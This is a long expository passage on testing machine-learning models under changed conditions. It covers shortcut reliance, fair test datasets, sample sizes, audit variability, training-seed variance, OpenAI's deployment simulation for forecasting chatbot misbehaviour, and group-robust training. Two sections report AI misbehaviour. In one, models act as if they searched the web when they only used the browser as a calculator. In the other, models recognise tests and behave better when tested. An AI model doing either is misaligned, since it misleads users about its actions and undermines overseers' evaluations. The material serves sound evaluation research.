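In 2023 Teney, Lin and colleagues found inverse patterns in several real datasets, where models that did better on the original data did worse on the changed data. Positive patterns are still common, so the critique doesn't refute the original finding. A maker can reasonably rely on a benchmark's trend line if its new customers differ from its old ones in the same way as the benchmark's two halves. But the line may not hold for a different change, and it isn't evidence that a model has no shortcuts. To check for a suspected shortcut, the maker needs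 test data in which that shortcut fails.

### Tests of recent models

Most tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still use everyday photos, short English captions and generic questions, much like the training data. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) adds that they rarely vary the wording of the question systematically. This is a serious gap for chatbots and assistants, because Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording instructions alone can make an agent fail.

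Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked models whether an object was in a photo. Some questions were about random objects, and others were about objects that the scene suggests, such as a remote control in a living room. The suggested objects were absent in half of the questions about them. Among 18 models, the ranking on random objects was nearly unrelated to the ranking on suggested ones (rank correlation −0.15). An app that checks whether a room has a smoke alarm mostly has to detect objects that belong in the scene, so its maker could choose the wrong model by relying on a general leaderboard.

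They also measured how far each model relied on the scene. They digitally erased an object, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. From the error rate they subtracted the error rate on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The subtraction is needed because some models tend to answer "yes" to everything, and because the editing itself might confuse them. The result, which they call reliance, gives a simple forecast:

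error in use ≈ error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of misleading questions.

Suppose model A gets 5% of ordinary questions and 45% of misleading ones wrong, a reliance of 40 points, while model B gets 10% and 20% wrong, a reliance of 10 points. If a tenth of users' questions are misleading, A has the lower overall error rate (9%, against 11% for B). If half are misleading, B has the lower rate (15%, against 25% for A). The two rates are equal when a sixth of the questions are misleading.

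Mohammad and Younis preregistered several tests in which about 80% of the questions were misleading. On two image collections, choosing a model by this formula instead of by its ordinary error cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. On a third, the formula did not help, though they had predicted it would. Few products face so many misleading questions, and the benefit would shrink with a smaller share. All the models were open, so the reliance of the leading commercial models remains unknown.

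Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, generate test images from captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds another object, a new description or a new background to the caption. A program discards captions that read unnaturally, an image generator draws the rest, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still visible. The researchers keep the image that most confuses a weak model, then repeat the process up to three times. One resulting image shows a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets.

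Accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers and about 23% for vision-language models that answer questions about images. Pictures chosen to cause errors in one weak model also caused errors in stronger models of other designs, so the models share some weaknesses. By the third round, the generated pictures were harder than ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D, two datasets designed to be difficult.

The procedure selects hard cases, including scenes that customers rarely photograph, such as dragonflies among planets, so these figures don't estimate how often a product will fail. People did not check the pictures, so the image generator may have caused some of the errors. A maker can use the method to find combinations worth testing, then photograph real examples of the ones its customers might encounter.

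The best vision-language model of the time scored only 37.9% on the questions that *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) built around shortcuts. Sound recognition has the same weakness. In *SpurAudio* (2026), models learned to recognise a sound from one or five examples. Their accuracy fell when the background noise in a test clip didn't match the examples, and fell further when it matched the examples of a different sound. A phone that learns its owner's doorbell from a few recordings made with the radio on might therefore mistake the radio for the doorbell.

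Labelling new test data is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled examples, for instance by using the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that most did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. They worked reasonably well on subgroups without a strong shortcut, but failed on subgroups tied to one. A model that follows a shortcut can be confident and wrong, which makes its confidence a poor guide to accuracy when a maker most needs an estimate, so it is hard to avoid labelling some data from the new conditions.

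### Obtaining fair test data

Test data about people should come from people who agreed to take part and described themselves. Few public datasets meet that standard. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes one that does, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). Sony AI built it to test models, including those that detect faces, verify identities and answer questions about pictures.

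FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. Data companies recruited the participants, who submitted photos of themselves, including old ones, and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and surroundings. The photos were taken with 785 camera models. Professional annotators marked features such as the outline of each body and the positions of the eyes and feet.

Participants signed consent forms covering the use of their biometric data. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony AI has committed to replacing withdrawn images as far as it can. The median participant who supplied images earned 12 times the applicable minimum wage. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and number plates, then checked every picture by hand.

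Sony AI collected 28,703 images for almost $308,500 and discarded nearly two-thirds of them. Of the discarded images, 5,855 had problems with consent or copyright forms. Checking, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, which brings the total to around $74 for each image kept, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Most makers could afford a collection of this kind for testing, but not one large enough to train a model.

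FHIBE covers places that most image collections neglect. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, but only 4.4% (about 450 images) come from Europe. Nobody pictured is under 18. A maker of a children's camera, or of a phone sold mainly in Europe, would need more data.

The detailed annotations helped explain some faults in existing models. Face detectors found people with "she/her" pronouns more reliably than people with "he/him" pronouns. For one detector, RetinaFace, a significant factor was having no visible hair, which among the men often meant baldness. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, mainly because they were less accurate on grey and white facial hair. Three models that verify identity were less accurate for women, which the researchers traced to women's more varied hairstyles. A maker could train on more varied hairstyles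 instead of just adding more photos of women.

The group on which a model performed worst also varied by model. RetinaFace did worst on a group of men with light skin and African ancestry, while another detector, MTCNN, did worst on a group of men with darker skin and European ancestry.

Results on FHIBE also differed from those on an older dataset, *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), for which trained annotators judged the apparent skin tone, age and gender of people in 32,000 images. Models that detect people did better with lighter skin on FACET but with darker skin on FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues found that one detector's accuracy varied with how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images showing most of the body, its results no longer differed significantly by skin tone.

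Visibility is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but a smaller sample also makes any difference harder to detect. The collections also use different skin tone scales, with six points in FHIBE and ten in FACET. A maker that had used only one of them might have adjusted for bias in the wrong direction.

FHIBE images are probably easier for models than the images in real use. People who photograph themselves for a paid project tend to stand in the middle of the frame, and models often scored higher on FHIBE than on images from the web. The FHIBE tests of general-purpose models used CLIP and BLIP-2, which are much older than the models in current products.

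Fair pay also gave people a reason to submit photos of someone else. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then searched online by hand for photos of 400 of the remaining participants, found 14 of them and removed those as well. At the same rate, around 55 of the participants it didn't search for would also have photos online. Some of those may be genuine, since people post photos of themselves, but a few false identities could distort the results for a small group.

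### How many examples a test needs

A small sample can easily hide a large difference. Suppose a speaker gets 5% of commands wrong for one group and 10% for another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of independent examples needed from each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With 5% and 10%, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. Smaller differences need far more. To tell 5% from 7.5%, the maker would need almost 1,500 examples per group.

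If the group makes up 2% of users and the maker samples commands at random, it needs about 21,600 commands (432 ÷ 0.02) to get 432 from that group. Recruiting members of the group directly is usually cheaper. A random sample is still useful for finding out how common each condition is and for checking that the recruits resemble ordinary users.

The formula assumes that every example is independent, which recordings from one person are not. Someone whom the speaker misunderstands once is likely to have trouble again. If each person makes m recordings and the correlation between one person's results is r, the sample has to grow by a factor of

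1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 20 recordings per speaker and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,250 recordings from 63 speakers. Adding more recordings per speaker soon makes little difference. With 200 each, the maker would need about 9,000 recordings from 46 speakers, and even with unlimited recordings of each speaker it would still need 44 speakers.

Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone divides FHIBE into 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, too few to measure error rates precisely. A model that made no mistakes on nine independent images could still have a true error rate as high as 28% for that group. Xiang and colleagues sensibly compared only groups with at least ten people, but this left the rarest combinations untested.

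Paired tests need fewer examples, because each recording is compared with an altered version of itself. Suppose that, out of all the commands tested, the speaker understands 6% only when a television is off and another 1%, by luck, only when it is on. That is again a difference of five points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect it. Pairing works for noise, lighting or wording, which a tester can change while keeping the rest of the example the same, but not for accents recorded from different people.

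### Comparing many groups

The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy for chance findings across many comparisons, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the sample needed to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate rises from about 430 to about 820 per group.

Comparing every pair of groups requires a much stricter threshold. Fifty groups make 1,225 pairs, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004%. Xiang and colleagues used this correction for their pairwise comparisons, so the differences they report are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may have missed real ones. A maker can run far fewer tests, and so use a less strict threshold, by comparing each group with a fixed standard, such as a maximum error rate of 10%, instead of with every other group.

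When a test covers many small groups, the one with the lowest accuracy is often there only by chance. If 20 groups all have a true error rate of 5% and the maker tests 100 examples from each, the worst group will typically show an error rate of about 9%. The maker should test that group again on new examples before spending money on a fix. It should also not assume that the other groups are fine, since a group with a real problem may have scored well by chance.

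### Whether an audit gives the same answer twice

Two careful auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if their samples differ. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) divided a collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors. Each measured how much more often a language model flagged comments about one group of people as toxic than comments about another. When the samples were alike, the middle 90% of the estimates spanned 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the samples differed greatly in their mix of comments, that range widened to 1.81, and many auditors found a bias in the opposite direction.

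Averaging such estimates doesn't solve the problem, because a sample with three comments about a group counts as much as one with 300. The researchers recommend adding up the counts and calculating one result. This correctly measures what users experience overall, but it can mislead someone looking for the cause. Suppose a smart speaker's error rate is 5% in quiet rooms and 20% in noisy ones, for adults and children alike. If 10% of adults' recordings and 90% of children's are noisy, the combined error rates are 6.5% and 18.5%. Children get worse service because the device handles noise poorly and more of their recordings are noisy. An auditor should report the combined result and the results for each condition.

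An audit is weak evidence if the company being audited picks the sample.

Audits that check whether a model treats similar people alike can give different results even when the people in the sample and the model's outputs stay the same. These audits compare the model's output for each person with its outputs for the most similar people in the data. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that small changes, such as different rounding or a new way of filling in missing values, can alter who counts as most similar and so change the audit's result. Maity calls the expected size of this change audit volatility. It tends to be smaller when each person's closest matches are clearly closer than everyone else, and when the audit compares each person with more people, because each match then counts for less.

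An auditor can estimate how much results vary under changed conditions by repeating the audit on slightly altered copies of the data and reporting the range of results, along with the usual margin of error. The range matters most when a result is close to the limit for release. If the limit is a 10% error rate and the product's error rate for a group is 9.5% on 430 examples, the true rate could be from about 7% to 12%. The maker has not yet shown that the product passes for that group, and needs either more examples or a better product.

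## Forecasting behaviour before release

Tests under changed conditions show how one trained model handles chosen examples. To decide whether to release a product, its maker also needs to estimate how often it will fail for real users, and whether the next version, trained the same way, will fail as often.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A number called the random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds end with different weights. Their scores on held-out data are usually almost the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently once conditions change.

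This is a separate problem from the shortcut in the doorbell example, where the van was the more accurate cue, so every run would learn to rely on it. If vans and uniforms were equally accurate, the cue a run learned could depend on chance, and you couldn't tell from the held-out score which one it was.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated test images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely helped to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. On ObjectNet's photos of household objects the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, so how much the copies vary depends on how the test images differ from the training images.

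Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photos from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Ten copies of a skin-condition model also seemed to vary by skin type. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again to see how much of it was due to chance. The copies varied clearly more than chance would explain on only one of the four skin types checked.

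Researchers trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times. All 100 models correctly identified what a pronoun referred to 96.0–96.5% of the time, but some linked occupations to gender much more strongly than others. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

### Retraining newer models

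In a recent example from speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobooks (*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*). The six runs had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobook speech. Their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, where the run with the best held-out score had the highest error rate.

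The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group in another test, varied by 4.68 points between training runs. The usual 95% margin of error, calculated from a single run, was 1.76 points wide. That margin accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for variation between training runs. Using 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the differences between runs but did not eliminate them.

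Averages can also hide variation in language models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of a small model, which differed in their random seed, on a test of how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. The overall score varied by 3.94 points between versions, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. Some of that difference is expected because a single category has fewer questions than the whole test.

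The choice of fine-tuning data can affect a model's measured bias far more than the random seed does. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model three times on each of two datasets and measured bias in its internal activity. The averages for the two datasets differed by 0.38, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.024.

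It is hard to say how much today's leading chatbots would change if retrained. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds became more alike late in training, though they agreed less on rare words than on common ones. Training with a reward signal may add variation because the model learns from answers it has sampled at random, according to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). Researchers rarely compare several seeds of a large model because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, even fine-tuning one is expensive.

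### Rewording and repeating the question

A single trained model can also behave inconsistently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, on reworded factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. But for up to 23% of questions, the usual result across the rewordings differed from the result for the original wording.

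*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) found the same pattern in decisions about money. AI models rewrote consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. Three AI systems then decided what each customer should receive. The share of complaints that were awarded money differed by at most half a percentage point between groups, but two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. A company using such a system could forecast its payouts to each group fairly accurately but still be unable to predict the decision for a particular customer.

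Even identical wording can produce different results. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their agent tasks five times and measured consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose two assistants each succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and scores 1. The other completes every task in three attempts out of five and scores 0.04. Consistency was modest even in models released in 2026, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

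### Measuring the spread for each subgroup

A maker that trains or fine-tunes its own model can measure this variation by training several copies that differ only in their random seed and scoring each copy on every subgroup. The table shows possible error rates for a smart speaker.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out speech | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
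| Children in noisy rooms | 12% | 17% | 11% | 14% | 21% | 15% |

A maker that trained only once and got run 3 would forecast an 11% error rate for children in noisy rooms. Routine retraining could then produce run 5, which has the same held-out score but almost twice that error rate.

Five runs still give only a rough forecast. If results are roughly normally distributed, a sixth run has a 95% chance of falling within

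average ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5),

where s is the standard deviation between runs, here 4.1 points, and 2.78 is the standard multiplier for five results. That range goes from about 3% to 27%. Some of the spread may come from having too few test recordings, which the maker can check by shuffling the subgroup labels, as D'Amour and colleagues did.

The maker can release the run that works best for children, but it should confirm the result on new recordings, since the best of five results is partly due to chance. It also has to repeat the subgroup tests after every retraining. The maker can also use the other runs by combining them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 1,500 medical models and found that combining several and giving no answer when they disagreed reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy.

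A company that buys a model can't retrain it, but it can ask each test question several times and in several wordings, then compare how much the answers vary for each subgroup. A few repeats may be enough for group averages. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that repeated sampling with different seeds made little difference to its group-level results for open-weight models.

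### How deployment simulation works

Measuring the spread shows how uncertain a test result is, but not how often the tested situations will come up. Deployment simulation estimates that frequency from past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version OpenAI developed for ChatGPT. Let Y be the model already in use and X the one awaiting release.

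1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with Y. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and remove names and other identifying details.
2. Have X write the next answer.
3. Search X's answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. For each known kind of misbehaviour c, have an AI grader with fixed instructions count the answers that show it. The share is written r_c(X → Y), where the arrow means that X is answering conversations that began with Y.
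5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X to get the actual rate, r_c(X), and compare it with the forecast.

If 12 of 100,000 simulated answers falsely claim that the model is working on something in the background, the forecast rate is about 12 per 100,000. Setting the grader's instructions beforehand matters because a maker could otherwise change what counts as misbehaviour to make the forecast look accurate.

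The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a fairer test than those for earlier models, which they made in retrospect. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after improving the simulation, which they did after the model's release, but finalised them before looking at the outcomes.

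### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing tests use difficult prompts, many of which had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI warns in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. Changes in these rates might still predict whether error rates in real use will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues checked this for the kinds of disallowed content that both the difficult prompts and simulation covered. Where the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

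Those percentages come from only 13 changes. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and using the difficult prompts did so for 7. Three of the six misses with the prompts involved extremist content, where no model had a recorded failure on them, so there was no basis for predicting a direction. Without those three changes, simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

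Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for forecasts from simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that assumed nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

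Williams and colleagues predicted that simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but overall it didn't, giving better forecasts for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. Its forecasts were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. A maker can't use this pattern directly, because it doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

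The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI would have expected a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

Simulation was better at discovering calculator hacking than at forecasting it. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of across these releases, so it is unclear how many others the search would catch.

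### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions the model works in. Replaying X's own conversations after release separates these causes:

r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X)].

The left side is the total error. The first bracket measures the effect of changed usage, because only the conversations differ. The second measures the effect of imperfect simulation, because the conversations come from the same release and only the conditions differ. These errors can cancel out. For example, if changed usage doubles a forecast and poor simulation halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

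For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of the factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers mainly blame a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that runs ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed it.

Tools are harder to reproduce. A web search may return different results a month later, and an assistant that edits files needs the files as they were at the time. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. For its coding agents, OpenAI had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. An AI judge then had to pick the real one from a pair, and it chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had only basic information. This rose to 49.5% when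 the simulator also had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart, though a different judge might still notice differences.

Changes in usage still matter. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this weekly variation, but the finding suggests that makers should replay their most recent conversations.

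### Models that recognise a test

A forecast will be too optimistic if a model behaves better when it detects a test. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some tests for misaligned behaviour. Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a conversation is a test, such as exam-style questions.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from every ordinary set of tests. A model that can recognise a test may not act on that, so the researchers also read the model's written reasoning. The model explicitly mentioned being tested in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of examples from two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour. This check would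 miss a model that recognised a test without writing it down.

### What past conversations cannot show

A replay covers only people who used the old product, and only conversations the maker is allowed to use. OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, coding, conversations with attached files and everyone who hadn't allowed it to use their data to improve models. The forecasts therefore don't cover, for example, someone who uploads a photo of a medicine label and asks about the dose.

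Old conversations also lack new features. If a new version of a chatbot remembers its users, conversations without memory can't show whether remembering them makes it more sycophantic. The method simulates only one answer, which follows earlier answers written by the old model. It could therefore miss a fault that builds up as a user and the new model respond to each other, although simulating several answers didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary trials. Long tasks need their own tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents, and recommends tests that match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

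If the maker expects a different mix of customers, it can reweight the replayed conversations, as with the noisy test recordings described earlier. But if the product launches in Mexico, new customers there may ask different questions from existing Spanish-speaking users, and reweighting can't correct for that.

Williams and colleagues published rates for all users together, so the study doesn't show whether simulation can forecast a gap between dialects. Simulation also finds only behaviours that the graders or the search are set up to detect. A replay before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to roll back would have helped only if someone had checked the answers for sycophancy.

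### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors seldom have access to a maker's user conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors agreed to publication in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. The average forecast using WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

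Auditors also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which can show that it is deliberately making something up. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be due to chance. Public conversations are therefore good enough to identify which problems are likely to be common, but not to set a precise limit. They may also work less well for other companies' chatbots, since WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT.

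### Putting a limit on rare faults

A test with no failures doesn't show that a product never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If the maker runs n trials without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 answers, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the maker can't discard that result and start again. The limit rises to about 4.7/n, so it needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

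This limit can be too low if the trials aren't independent, if they aren't a random sample of real use, or if the grader misses failures. For example, asking 300 questions 100 times each gives 30,000 answers, but they aren't independent trials of what users will ask. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the maker needs about 37,500 trials with no detected failure to support the same limit.

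Small groups need their own calculation. If 30,000 randomly chosen conversations produce no failures and 2% of them are in a certain dialect, only 600 come from that group, and its failure rate could still be as high as one in 200. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 conversations in the dialect without a failure, far more than the number needed to compare groups on common errors.

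Random replay is impractical for very rare faults. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

A maker can concentrate its tests on situations where it suspects a serious fault. OpenAI has a method, LASER, for picking out conversations especially useful for evaluating safety. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are about medicines. If 30,000 randomly chosen conversations about medicines produce no dangerous advice, the rate within that topic is probably below one in 10,000, so dangerous advice about medicines probably affects less than one in a million of all conversations. Establishing the same limit by replaying conversations chosen at random from all topics would take three million of them. But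 the targeted test does not cover the other 99% of conversations, so the maker still needs a random sample to look for faults it did not suspect.

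## Correcting a bias once it is found

A maker can correct a bias in the data, in the training or in the finished product. Changing the data can remove the cause but usually means retraining the model. A change to the finished product can take effect the same day, but it leaves the bias in the model. The table lists the main options by stage, starting with the data.

| Remedy | What speaks for it | How it can fail |
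|---|---|---|
| Collect missing data | Adds information that no change to training can supply | The new data come from too few people or contain the same shortcut |
| Relabel | Helps where more data would only repeat a prejudice | The new raters share the old raters' tastes |
| Rebalance or filter | Quick, and needs no new examples | Discards useful data, as quality filters often do with dialects |
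| Change the training objective | Aims directly at the worst-served group | Needs a group label for every training example |
| Retrain the last layer | Takes minutes and leaves most of the model alone | Can't help if the network never learned the right feature |
| Add an instruction | Takes effect at once and is easy to undo | Often works only partly, and can misfire in cases nobody considered |
| Let the product decline | Avoids a wrong answer where one would do harm | May turn away some groups far more often than others |
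| Withdraw the feature | Stops the harm while engineers look for the cause | Everyone loses the feature, including people it served well |

Instructions are often a stopgap, like the one OpenAI gave its coding agent to stop it mentioning goblins.

Letting a product decline requests when it is unsure can raise its measured accuracy while users get less done. Suppose a voice assistant gets 70 of every 100 commands right for people with one accent. Its maker then has it say "sorry, I didn't catch that" when its confidence is low. It now declines 40 of the 100 commands, including 15 it would have got right. It gets 55 of the remaining 60 right, so its accuracy rises to 92%, but people with that accent now complete 55 commands instead of 70. The maker should therefore count completed commands for each group as well as errors.

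### Training for the worst group

Suppose n_g of the n training examples belong to group g, and L_g(θ) is the average penalty, or loss, on that group for a model with weights θ. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples,

minimise over θ: Σ_g (n_g / n) × L_g(θ).

Group-robust training minimises the largest loss over the groups,

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ).

In the earlier voice assistant example, if the loss is the error rate, the largest group loss is 30% under rule 1, which does badly on accent B, and 6% under rule 2. Group-robust training therefore picks rule 2, no matter how rare accent B is in the data.

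Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical training method called group DRO. It gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, so that examples from those groups change the model more. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training. The finished model can be used without information about which group a user belongs to.

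### The Waterbirds experiment

To test the method, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the set of bird photos mentioned earlier. They cut birds out of existing photos and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, and only 56 of the 4,795 showed a waterbird on land. In the test images, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

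The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network. The averages weight each group by its share of the training images.

| Training method | Regularisation | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images | Average, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 100% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Group-robust | Standard | 100% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Ordinary | Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
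| Group-robust | Strong penalty on large weights | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Ordinary | Stopped after one pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| Group-robust | Stopped after one pass | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. With the standard amount, both networks classified every training image correctly, probably by memorising the unusual ones. Every group's training loss was therefore close to zero, which gave group-robust training little to correct. It still helped on Waterbirds, but on celebrity portraits the worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group-robust training.

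Under stronger regularisation, the network could no longer fit every image. Accuracy on the small groups, which hardly affect the average, fell with ordinary training but not with group-robust training.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training images and new ones. With the strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before selecting the group with the highest total, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

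Compared with ordinary training, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. The researchers tuned the settings for each method using a separate set of images with balanced backgrounds, which a maker who has only biased data wouldn't have.

### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

Much simpler methods do almost as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly discarded examples until every group was the size of the smallest, then trained as usual (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*). On Waterbirds, this left 224 of the 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group-robust training in the same study. So few images were probably enough because the network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet.

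Across four datasets, accuracy on the worst-performing group averaged 78.8% with balancing, 80.5% with group-robust training and 73.5% with ordinary training. Balancing was about seven times as fast as group-robust training and similarly accurate, except on a set of sentence pairs, where it scored 68.9% and group-robust training scored 78.0%.

A maker who doesn't want to discard data can give small groups more weight instead. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 photos of waterbirds on land would count about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 photos of landbirds on land. Any mislabelled photo among the 56 would get the same extra weight. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this method, it worked nearly as well as group-robust training on Waterbirds but slightly worse than ordinary training on the sentence pairs.

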